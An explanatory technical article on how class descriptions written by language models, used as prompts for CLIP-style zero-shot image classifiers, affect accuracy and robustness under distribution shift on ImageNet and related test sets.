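# Class descriptions as prompts for CLIP-style classifiers and their effect on robustness

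## How a CLIP-style model classifies with text, and what robustness means

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns an image into a vector of numbers, and its text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. The term "CLIP-style model" covers CLIP and other models with the same design, such as Google's ALIGN and the open-source OpenCLIP.

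A CLIP-style model can compare any image with any text, so it can sort images into classes without further training. The user writes a short text for each class, and the model assigns each image to the class whose text matches it best. By default, the text contains little more than the class name, as in "a photo of a cougar". Many methods replace or extend this with a description of what a cougar looks like. One hope is that a description makes the classifier rely on the animal itself rather than its usual surroundings, so that it stays accurate under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model was tuned or first tested on and those it is later given. Testing this requires care about how the text enters the classifier and what "robust" means.

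### From two encoders to a classifier

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. Each step of this contrastive training computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch, then adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. The method requires only images that come with text, not a fixed list of classes.

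To classify, write $f(x)$ for the vector of image $x$ and $g(t)$ for the vector of text $t$, both scaled to length one. Their inner product is the affinity, $A(x,t)=\langle f(x), g(t)\rangle$. With one text $t_y$ for each class $y$, the probability of class $y$ is, in the notation of Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*,

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(A(x,t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(A(x,t_{y'})/\tau\big)}.$$

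This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and a small $\tau$ magnifies small differences between scores. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training but capped $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01.

Suppose an image has an affinity of 0.27 with "a photo of a cougar" and 0.25 with "a photo of a lynx", and these are the only classes. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives scores (logits) of 27 and 25, so the probability of cougar is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. At a temperature of 1, it would be 50.5%. Cougar wins in both cases because temperature doesn't change the ranking. Adding classes can also lower confidence. If 998 more classes each had an affinity of 0.20 with the image, cougar would still win, but its probability would fall to about 49%, because many small terms add up in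 the denominator.

An ordinary image classifier ends in a layer with one weight vector per class, learned from labelled images. Each class's score is the inner product of its weight vector with the image vector. A zero-shot classifier, which uses texts and no labelled images of the task, has the text vectors $g(t_y)$ as its weight vectors. Changing the prompts therefore changes only the last layer. A better prompt can give a class a better direction in the space of image vectors, but it cannot recover details that the image encoder left out.

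A bare class name can produce poor classifier weights. "Crane" names both a bird and a machine, so a single text vector has to represent both. *From What to How* (2025) identifies over 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including ambiguous names, and reports that CLIP handles ambiguity much worse than linear classifiers but is less affected by misleading visual cues.

### Several texts for one class

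Nothing limits a class to one text. With $K$ texts $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for a class, a common approach is to average their affinities with the image. Because the inner product is linear,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle f(x), g(t_k)\rangle=\Big\langle f(x),\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(t_k)\Big\rangle .$$

An image's average affinity with many prompts equals its affinity with the mean of their vectors. A class with eighty prompts, or ten descriptive phrases, therefore still has one weight vector, and the extra texts affect classification only by moving that vector. They add no computation at test time, since one can compute the mean once and store it.

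The mean of several different unit vectors has length less than one, and it gets shorter as the texts differ more. If an implementation rescales the mean to length one, it multiplies that class's affinities by a constant, which is larger for classes with more varied texts. For example, two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a mean of length 0.949, so rescaling raises an affinity of 0.26 to 0.274. At a temperature of 0.01, that is an increase of 1.4 logits. Only differences between classes affect the prediction, so most of this increase cancels when all classes have similarly varied texts, though some may remain. The identity also fails for rules that are not averages, such as scoring a class by its best-matching text.

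### The kinds of text

The experiments on descriptions compare five main kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Example for the class "cougar" | Contains the class name? |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | "a photo of a cougar" | Yes |
| Template ensemble | the mean of "a photo of a large cougar", "a photo of a little cougar" and others | Yes |
| Class name plus descriptors | the mean of "a photo of a cougar, which has a small head", "a photo of a cougar, which has tawny fur" and others | Yes |
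| Full sentence with the name | "A cougar is a large, tawny cat with a muscular build" | Yes |
| Description without the name | "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head" | No |

Radford and colleagues built the standard template ensemble for ImageNet by averaging the vectors of 80 templates. A descriptor is one short attribute phrase, and its wording in the table follows *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to generate the description without the name.

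The content of a class description depends on the instructions given to the language model that writes it. Li and colleagues wanted only core features, the visible properties that make an object a member of its class, so they told GPT-4 to leave out an animal's function, surroundings and usual environment. They point out that an earlier method, which asked for a description of "an image from the internet", may also bring in background. Automatically written descriptors can also name features that the images don't show. Roth and colleagues found that GPT-3 had written "a sour and spicy smell" as a descriptor, and "webbed feet" for Peking duck in a dataset of dishes.

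The meaning of a gain depends a good deal on which two rows of the table a study compares. Going from one default prompt to ten descriptor prompts changes both the number of texts and their content, so averaging alone could explain a gain. A template ensemble is a fairer baseline because it also averages many texts but contains almost no information about appearance. If the prompts include the class name, the name may account for most of the accuracy. Descriptions without the name are a harder test because only they have to identify the class by appearance.

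### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and from five test sets that differ from it. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original process. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as art and patterns, of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes. ObjectNet shows everyday objects rotated, against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints, and it shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, misclassified. These photographs come from 200 classes.

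Two more test sets come from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that arise in real use. In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the shifted test images come from camera locations absent from the training data. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the model identifies the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image, and the shifted test images come from later years than the training images.

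In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on images from the reference distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on shifted images. For a zero-shot CLIP model, these labels are partly a convention. ImageNet-Sketch is meant to be out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet, but the hundreds of millions of web images used to train a CLIP model may include many sketches.

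### Three things "more robust" can mean

The simplest claim is that a method raised OOD accuracy. Users of the classifier care most about this, but it does not show that the method helped with the distribution shift specifically, because a method that improves the model on all data also raises OOD accuracy.

Claiming that the gap between ID and OOD accuracy shrank is different from claiming that OOD accuracy rose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy and another with 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

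The gap has its own weakness, which is that it takes no account of how OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy. Across 78 standard ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that ID accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. So they fitted a curve $\beta$ that gives the OOD accuracy one would expect from a standard model with a given ID accuracy, and defined effective robustness as the distance above it:

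$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}).$$

A standard model on the curve has $\rho=0$. The third claim is that $\rho$ went up.

As a hypothetical example of how the claims differ, suppose that around these accuracies a standard model's OOD accuracy is 33 points below its ID accuracy.

| Prompt | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Expected OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
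|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 68 | 50 | 18 | 35 | 15 |
| A | 70 | 51.5 | 18.5 | 37 | 14.5 |
| B | 60 | 44 | 16 | 27 | 17 |

Prompt A raises OOD accuracy by 1.5 points, which a paper could fairly report as an improvement under distribution shift. But it raises ID accuracy by 2 points, so the gap widens slightly, and effective robustness falls. Prompt A therefore makes the classifier better without making it more robust. Prompt B looks more robust because it narrows the gap and raises effective robustness, but it is less accurate on every image set. Replacing half of the default classifier's answers with random guesses among many classes would also narrow the gap, by half, but ID and OOD accuracy would drop to about 34% and 25%. For this reason, Taori and colleagues ask that a useful method raise both effective robustness and OOD accuracy.

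Real prompts can behave much like prompt A. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for words to add to CLIP's prompts. With ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller released image encoders, the new prompts raised accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 65.2% and on ImageNet-V2 by the same amount. But accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.1% on ImageNet-R and by 0.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

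Fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled images of the task, can make the measures diverge much more. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the larger CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 81.3%. Accuracy also rose under one distribution shift, ImageNet-V2 (from 61.9% to 70.6%), but fell under two others, ImageNet-R (from 77.6% to 65.6%) and ImageNet-A (from 50.1% to 36.6%).

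Raw gaps can also mislead because the test sets differ in their classes. The zero-shot model in that comparison scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, probably in part because ImageNet-R has 200 classes rather than 1,000. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring ID accuracy on the matching subset of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A also needs separate treatment, because a single smooth curve does not fit its results. All of its images were misclassified by a ResNet-50, so standard models weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and stronger ones improve steeply.

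### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

In 2021, CLIP stood out for keeping its accuracy under distribution shift much better than standard ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reaches 76.1% on ImageNet, 35.1% on ImageNet-R and 22.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder reaches only 59.9% on ImageNet, but 60.5% on ImageNet-R and 35.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the robustness gap by up to 75%. Their intuition was that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet. Language was another possible explanation, since CLIP learns from sentences and classifies with them.

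Later experiments suggest that CLIP's robustness comes mostly from its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two models followed roughly the same line, so learning from text added no effective robustness. They also trained a model on 15 million Flickr images without captions, and then with class names found by simple text matching. This model came close to CLIP's effective robustness on that data. They concluded that a more diverse set of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's extra robustness.

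That raises the suspicion that CLIP was trained on the test images. Radford and colleagues checked for overlap between their training data and their evaluation datasets and found a median of 2.2%. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this more directly on LAION, a public web dataset. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION's 400-million-image version, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image is, about 8.3 million out of 201 million, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while a standard ImageNet model with the same ID accuracy would score about 14%. Close matches to the test images therefore account for a few points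 of CLIP's advantage, and most of it remains without them.

The pruned data still contained many other sketches, however, and these seem to matter more. In a 2024 follow-up, Mayilvahanan's group removed all non-natural images, such as drawings and paintings, from the training data, and CLIP's performance under shift dropped to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) built on that result by training small CLIP models on controlled data. A model trained almost entirely on natural images classified 19.5% of test sketches correctly. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. CLIP therefore generalizes to a style absent from its training data, but only partially.

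Researchers still disagree about the role of language. Kempf and colleagues found that their CLIP models outperformed ordinary classifiers at every level of image diversity, and they suggest that richer captions may be the reason. This is hard to reconcile with what Fang and colleagues found, that text adds nothing once the images are the same. The experiments used different data, and the safest reading is that image diversity matters most and captions may also help.

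In addition to training, Fang and colleagues examined whether the prompts used at test time contribute to robustness. They ran over a hundred experiments on an already trained CLIP model, using the standard templates, no templates, or random words around the class name. They also swapped in synonyms and averaged from 1 to 80 templates. The choice of prompt substantially affected accuracy. Effective robustness rose in some cases, but only where accuracy fell substantially, as with prompt B above, and mixing in random guesses produced the same change. However, none of these prompts described what a class looks like.

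## Accuracy under shift when descriptions replace default prompts

In autumn 2022, two groups used a language model to write descriptions for CLIP's prompts. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, attached short descriptors to each class name. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, replaced the templates with full sentences, in a method called CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models). Both groups reported higher accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted versions they tested. In later tests, which cover more kinds of shift, descriptions usually improve accuracy less under shift than on ImageNet, and they can lower it on ImageNet-R.

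### From a language model's answer to a class weight

Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 which features help distinguish a given class in a photo. Their prompt included one or two sample answers, such as a list for the lemur with "long tail" and "large eyes", and ended with a hyphen, which led GPT-3 to continue with a bulleted list. Each line became a descriptor, which they joined to the class name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". They kept the name because many descriptors only make sense relative to a class. For example, a mouse's long tail is shorter than an elephant's short tail.

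The score of a class is the average affinity between its texts and the image. Averaging instead of summing keeps a class from scoring higher just because it has more descriptors. It also lets a class score well when a feature is missing from the image, such as a tail hidden behind a tree. Menon and Vondrick present the separate affinities as an explanation of each decision, since a user can see which descriptors scored high. But each class still has only one weight vector, so the classifier never requires any particular feature to be present.

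For CuPL on ImageNet, Pratt and colleagues gave GPT-3 five requests for each class. The requests for a cougar include "What does a cougar look like?", "How can you identify a cougar?" and "Describe an image from the internet of a cougar". Li and colleagues later avoided the last wording. GPT-3 answered each request ten times, with a setting that makes its answers vary a lot, and each answer stopped at the first period. This gave 50 sentences per class, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." The sentences normally include the class name. Pratt and colleagues combined them like a template ensemble, averaging their embeddings and rescaling the mean to length one.

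GPT-3 wrote all these texts without seeing any images, and some are wrong for the dataset. Menon and Vondrick found that it described "Vespa", a scooter class in ImageNet, as a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. CLIP can also misinterpret a correct descriptor. The text "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched stock photos of jaguars particularly well, most of all when they had "stock" printed on them.

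### How the baseline sets the size of the gain

Menon and Vondrick compared their descriptors with the bare class name, without "a photo of a". Pratt and colleagues compared CuPL with the ensemble of 80 templates, a much stronger baseline. Later papers report scores between these two, including those by Roth and colleagues; Xue, Han and colleagues (*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, 2025); Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Heuristic Prompting*, 2026); and Gare, Shi and colleagues (*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, 2026). The table combines these papers' ImageNet accuracies, in percent, for four of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, from the weakest to the strongest.

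| Text for each class | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | 55.31 | 58.46 | 64.05 | 71.58 |
| One template | 58.18 | 62.01 | 66.7 | 73.46 |
| Ensemble of 80 templates | – | 63.36 | 68.31 | 75.54 |
| Class name plus descriptors | 59.47 | 62.97 | 68.03 | 75.00 |
| CuPL sentences | – | 64.38 | 69.62 | 76.69 |

With ViT-L/14, Menon and Vondrick's descriptors are 3.4 points better than the bare name, 1.5 points better than one template and 0.5 points worse than the template ensemble. They are also slightly worse than the ensemble with the two smaller ViT encoders. Pratt and colleagues suggest that the descriptors' strict list format may reduce accuracy. CuPL beats the ensemble by 1.0 to 1.3 points with all three encoders.

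Gare and colleagues' tests under shift use a ResNet-50 encoder and start from 55.31%, the score with the bare class name. Xue and colleagues report 58.18% for the same encoder with an ordinary template, so adding "a photo of a" raises the score by about 2.9 points. Measured from 58.18%, Gare and colleagues' gain from descriptors shrinks from 4.2 points to about 1.3. Xue and colleagues added their descriptions to the template and gained 1.8 points, reaching 60.02%. Wang and colleagues report 59.9% for this encoder, probably with a template ensemble, which is slightly above Gare and colleagues' score with descriptors.

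Most of these comparisons also change the number of texts per class. The appendix to *What does a platypus look like?* includes a few with only one text per class, all using ViT-L/14. One sentence from GPT-3 gave an accuracy of 74.24%, against 73.46% for "a photo of a" and the class name. One definition from WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its classes, gave 73.44%. The first sentence of the Wikipedia article gave only 68.20%. So a single description can help a little, but accurate information about a class is not enough. The text probably also has to resemble the captions on which CLIP was trained, and an encyclopedia's first sentence often gives more information about what a thing is than about how it looks.

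Averaging over more sentences raised accuracy further. Ten sentences from one request to GPT-3 scored 75.71%, and all 50 sentences from five requests scored 76.69%. Sentences from ChatGPT, a newer model, scored 76.09%, below the full GPT-3 set but above the template ensemble.

### Results on the shifted test sets

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method gained or lost when descriptions replaced the baseline prompts. Every description in the table contains the class name or is used alongside it.

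| Study and encoder | Baseline | ImageNet (ID) | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick, ViT-B/32 | Bare name | +4.51 | +3.62 | – | – | – |
| Menon and Vondrick, ViT-L/14 | Bare name | +3.42 | +3.97 | – | – | – |
| Gare and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Bare name | +4.16 | +3.45 | +2.17 | +2.59 | −0.78 |
| Gare and colleagues, ResNet-50 | One template | about +1.3 | +1.50 | +0.45 | +1.90 | +1.12 |
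| Roth and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | One template | +1.11 | +1.11 | +0.36 | −0.44 | −0.85 |
| Pratt and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 80 templates | +1.15 | +0.99 | +0.45 | – | – |

The ID entry in the fourth row is the only entry that combines results from two papers, because it uses Xue and colleagues' template score.

On ImageNet-V2, the change in accuracy stays close to the ID change in every row. One would expect this from a generally better classifier, because accuracy on the two sets normally moves together. In Menon and Vondrick's results, the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 grew from 6.6 to 7.5 points with ViT-B/32 but shrank from 6.3 to 5.7 with ViT-L/14.

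ImageNet-Sketch is a larger shift. Descriptions improve accuracy on it in all four comparisons, but only by a third to a half as much as on ImageNet. Pratt and colleagues describe CuPL as maintaining CLIP's robustness. CuPL did raise accuracy on sketches from 59.60% to 60.05%, but the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch also widened, from 15.9 to 16.6 points.

To see what this implies for effective robustness, let $b$ be the slope of the curve for standard models, meaning the OOD gain that normally comes with one extra point of ID accuracy. For a small change in the prompt,

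$$\Delta\rho\approx\Delta\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}-b\,\Delta\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}.$$

For Roth and colleagues' result on sketches, the change in effective robustness is $0.36-1.11b$, where $b$ is the slope of the standard models' curve. This is positive only if $b$ is below 0.32. The threshold is 0.39 for CuPL and 0.52 for Gare and colleagues' comparison with the bare name. Descriptions therefore raise effective robustness on sketches only if standard models gain unusually little accuracy on sketches as they improve on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, effective robustness falls wherever ID accuracy rises and ImageNet-R accuracy falls, provided the curve slopes upward.

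One weakness of that conclusion is that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 classes, whereas the ID gains are averages over all 1,000. Descriptions don't help all classes equally. With CuPL, accuracy rose by about 40 points on some ImageNet classes. If the 200 classes in ImageNet-R happen to have poor descriptions, their ID accuracy might have fallen too. Comparing ID accuracy on the matching classes, as Taori and colleagues do, would show whether it did.

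The loss on ImageNet-R is also stronger evidence of a real drop in accuracy than the loss on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so the loss of 0.44 points in Roth and colleagues' test is a net loss of 33 images. If the new prompts changed whether the answer was right on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.37 points, and the loss could easily be chance. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, so the standard error under the same assumption would be about 0.18 points, and the loss of 0.85 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

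### Why ImageNet-R can go either way

Gare and colleagues report that descriptors scored 57.32% on ImageNet-R, 0.78 points below the bare class name and 1.12 points above "A photo of a" plus the name. The sign of the effect depends on the baseline here because the template itself lowered accuracy by almost two points.

The same template raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 31.57% to 33.30%, even though sketches aren't photos. The mismatch between the word "photo" and paintings or cartoons therefore can't explain both results on its own.

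The effect of descriptions is clearest when nothing else in the prompt changes. Gare and colleagues compared descriptor prompts with bare class names, both without "a photo of a", while Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" in both prompts. Adding descriptions lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by about 0.8 points in both comparisons, which used different encoders. I would give these two losses more weight than the gain, which mixes the effect of the descriptors with the effect of dropping the template.

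Gare and colleagues blame the language model that writes the descriptors. Given only the class name, it describes the typical appearance of the class, and shifted images may look different. For example, GPT-3 listed red as a feature of strawberries, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colorless line drawings. This explanation is plausible for individual classes and fits the small gains on sketches, but it fits the overall pattern less well. If wrong colors were the main problem, accuracy should fall most on black-and-white sketches, yet it rises there and falls on ImageNet-R, where much of the art is in color.

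If descriptions fail because they don't match the shifted images, rewriting them for the shift should help. Menon and Vondrick tried this on a small set of wedding photographs from different cultures. GPT-3 had described a wedding with a groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick added sets of descriptors with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and used the best-matching set to score "wedding". Accuracy on the non-Western weddings rose considerably. However, they already knew what was wrong with the original descriptors, and a user facing an unfamiliar shift would not.

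Gare and colleagues automated a similar step by describing the style of the images instead of the classes. They used unlabeled images from a shifted test set to find attributes that were more common there than in ImageNet, and put the top five into a template, as in "A cartoon photo of a" followed by the class name. With ResNet-50, this scored 35.31% on ImageNet-Sketch and 59.29% on ImageNet-R, compared with 33.75% and 57.32% for GPT-3's class descriptors. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the style template used images from the test set.

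### Classes that differ in small details

Some of the clearest losses from using descriptions occur when classes are similar. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, Roth and colleagues found that descriptors lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%, while an ensemble of 30 templates scored 58.38%. With ViT-L/14, CuPL scored 76.49% using three general-purpose requests to GPT-3, compared with 77.53% for the standard templates. Nine requests written specifically for cars raised CuPL's accuracy to 77.63%, only 0.1 points above the standard templates.

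Roth and colleagues suspect that the descriptors are coarser than the classes. GPT-3 gives the "BMW Active Hybrid" and the "BMW 1 Series" similar descriptions that would fit almost any BMW, and this moves the vectors of the two classes too close together. A simplified calculation shows what else has to happen. Suppose each weight vector is a mixture of a name vector $n$ and a shared description vector $d$, with a share $a$ for the description. Then

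$$w_1-w_2=\big[(1-a)n_1+ad\big]-\big[(1-a)n_2+ad\big]=(1-a)(n_1-n_2).$$

The difference between the two classes shrinks, but its direction stays the same, so an image that was closer to the first BMW remains closer to it. Identical descriptions would therefore not make the classifier confuse these two cars. The harm probably comes from accidental differences between the descriptions. If one list mentions alloy wheels and the other mentions a large grille, even though both cars have both features, that difference can outweigh the weakened signal from the names.

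Measurements by Xue and colleagues support the idea that such descriptors carry little information. They compared prompts containing the class's own descriptor with prompts containing another class's descriptor, using affinities multiplied by 100 as scores, as CLIP does before the softmax. The right descriptor raised the average score by 0.52 on a dataset of textures, but by only 0.02 on FGVC Aircraft, a dataset of 100 aircraft types. On FGVC Aircraft, using the right class name instead of a wrong one raised the score by 4.16.

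The effect of descriptions on aircraft accuracy varies between studies. They lowered it by 0.1 points in Xue and colleagues' test with ResNet-50, but raised it by 2.0 points in Roth and colleagues' test and by 3.2 points with CuPL and ViT-L/14. Descriptions therefore don't always reduce accuracy when classes differ only in fine details. CuPL's largest gain was on textures, where accuracy rose from 55.20% to 61.70%. A description can add more to the name of a texture than to a name such as "2000 AM General Hummer SUV", which already identifies a car precisely.

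### Selecting and weighting descriptions

Later methods try to keep the useful descriptions and discard the rest. Roth and colleagues found that the simplest rule, scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor, lowers accuracy. A single accidental match can then decide the answer. With ViT-B/32, this rule scored 61.67% on ImageNet, compared with 63.12% for averaging over descriptors and 62.01% for the plain template.

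Gare and colleagues use ImageNet's training images to select attributes from a large pool drawn from existing datasets and GPT-3. They measure each attribute's affinity with the images. They then train a linear classifier on these affinities to find the attributes that best identify each class, and keep the top 5, 10 or 100. This step uses labels, so the resulting classifier is not strictly zero-shot, although the selection never uses the shifted images. The scores below are for ResNet-50, with the class name in every prompt.

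| Texts added to the class name | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.31 | 49.39 | 31.58 | 20.92 | 58.10 |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 59.47 | 52.84 | 33.75 | 23.51 | 57.32 |
| Top 5 selected attributes | 59.53 | 53.33 | 33.12 | 22.79 | 56.30 |
| Top 10 selected attributes | 60.18 | 53.40 | 33.66 | 23.43 | 57.49 |
| Top 100 selected attributes | 60.80 | 53.95 | 34.27 | 24.00 | 59.04 |

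Only the version with 100 attributes is more accurate than GPT-3's descriptors on all five test sets. With five attributes, selection from ImageNet images makes almost no difference on ImageNet and lowers accuracy on three of the four shifted sets. The improvement from 5 to 100 attributes could come from better coverage of each class or from averaging more texts. Gare and colleagues put little weight on these results because, once the class name is in the prompt, much of the gain from any descriptor method may be due to averaging. Roth and colleagues test that possibility directly with random words.

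In a separate test, Gare and colleagues isolated a shift in color by collecting pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colors, such as purple lemons. CLIP's accuracy was 81.02% on ordinary pictures and 51.25% on the unusual ones. Prompts with selected attributes raised these scores to 85.63% and 55.09%. The gain was slightly larger on the ordinary pictures, so the gap grew from 29.8 to 30.5 points.

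Liu and colleagues change both the content of the descriptions and how they are combined. Their method, concept-guided Bayesian classification, first finds the ten class names most similar to each class according to CLIP's text encoder. GPT-4.1 then writes 50 short visual features that distinguish the class from those neighbors. The method joins random groups of three features with "or" and selects 16 or 50 of these combinations that differ as much as possible from one another. Each prompt includes the class name before the features, as in "A photo of a beagle with" followed by the features.

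The method is called Bayesian because it treats the feature that best explains an image as unknown and sums the evidence for a class over many possible features, each with a weight that depends on the image. In practice, the weight depends on how far a prompt's affinity lies from the median for its class. Suppose five prompts have affinities of 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.35 with an image. Their mean is 0.274, but the method gives the outlier, 0.35, almost no weight, so the score ends up near 0.26. Because the weights change from image to image, a class has no single fixed weight vector, unlike in methods that take a plain average.

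With ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues report that the plain average of 50 such prompts scored 68.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the template ensemble's 68.4%. Weighting raised the score to 69.4%. They report 66.5% for CuPL with 50 sentences, whereas Pratt and colleagues reported 69.62% with the same encoder. This difference of roughly 3 points is larger than most of the gains being compared. Different sentences or class names might explain it. If Pratt and colleagues' figure is right, the 2026 method is no better than CuPL on ImageNet. Its advantage is clearer across eleven datasets, where it averages 69.3%, compared with 67.9% for CuPL and 64.4% for the template ensemble.

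Liu and colleagues also tested their method on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. It clearly outperformed CLIP with a default prompt, and weighting the prompts worked better than averaging them equally. Under large shifts, it did worse than methods that leave the class descriptions unchanged and instead classify many altered copies of each test image, such as random crops, and combine the answers. Liu and colleagues then combined their prompts with such copies, keeping only the 10% of copies on which the classifier was most confident, and beat the earlier copy-based methods by an average of two points. Processing ImageNet took about two and a half hours with the copies and under three minutes without them.

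Xue and colleagues likewise found that changing the image input adds to the gain from descriptions. They cut each image into nine random crops and matched these to nine descriptions, so that a description of a beak could match a crop that shows the beak. With ResNet-50, descriptions alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.18% to 60.02%. Averaging the crops raised it further to 61.17%, and matching them to descriptions raised it to 61.31%. On FGVC Aircraft, where descriptions alone had not helped, averaging raised accuracy from 17.16% to 18.86%, and matching raised it to 19.11%. Most of the additional gain therefore came from using crops rather than from matching them to descriptions.

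## Prompts that name the broader category or the image's setting

A prompt can also name the class's broader category, such as "breed" for a boxer, or the image's setting, meaning its background, style or quality. Either can raise accuracy about as much as describing what the class looks like. Naming the setting is also one of the few prompt changes that can help more under distribution shift than on ImageNet.

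### One category for a whole dataset

"Boxer" can mean a dog breed or an athlete. In the prompt "A photo of a breed: a boxer", the text encoder processes "breed" and "boxer" together, which should move the text vector toward pictures of dogs. Roth and colleagues generated such prompts automatically by giving GPT-3 a dataset's class names and asking what they have in common. The answers included "food" for Food101, a dataset of dishes, and "land use" for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. For ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and a texture dataset, the answers were too general to use (such as "object"), so the researchers kept the default prompt.

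All classes in a dataset get the same category word, which limits how it can help. Suppose the word only added a fixed vector $c$ to every text vector. Then

$$\langle f(x),\,g(t_y)+c\rangle=\langle f(x),g(t_y)\rangle+\langle f(x),c\rangle .$$

Ignoring the rescaling to length one, the last term is the same for every class, so it would not change the ranking. Any gain must come from the category word affecting some names more than others. For example, it should affect "boxer" more than "beagle".

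With ViT-B/32, naming the category in the prompt raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 40.78% to 48.86%, and average accuracy over eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.96%. EuroSAT accounts for over 60% of the average gain. Menon and Vondrick's descriptors averaged less with this encoder, at 58.56%, but they did better than category prompts with ViT-L/14 (69.14% against 68.32%) and ResNet-50 (54.77% against 53.80%).

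Roth and colleagues swapped the categories between datasets to test whether the category's meaning matters. The table shows ViT-B/32's accuracy with each category.

| Dataset | No category | "bird" | "land use" | "place" | "food" | "breed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 51.28 | 52.23 | 52.62 | 51.47 | 52.47 | 51.50 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.78 | 41.89 | 48.86 | 40.61 | 47.81 | 44.19 |
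| Places365 (scenes) | 39.12 | 37.65 | 38.71 | 39.31 | 38.12 | 37.28 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.59 | 79.86 | 81.98 | 83.35 | 84.66 | 79.41 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 85.06 | 83.65 | 82.42 | 79.91 | 83.54 | 86.73 |

The results on pet images are the clearest evidence that the meaning of the category named in the prompt matters. Naming the right category raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and every wrong category lowered it, by up to 5.2 points.

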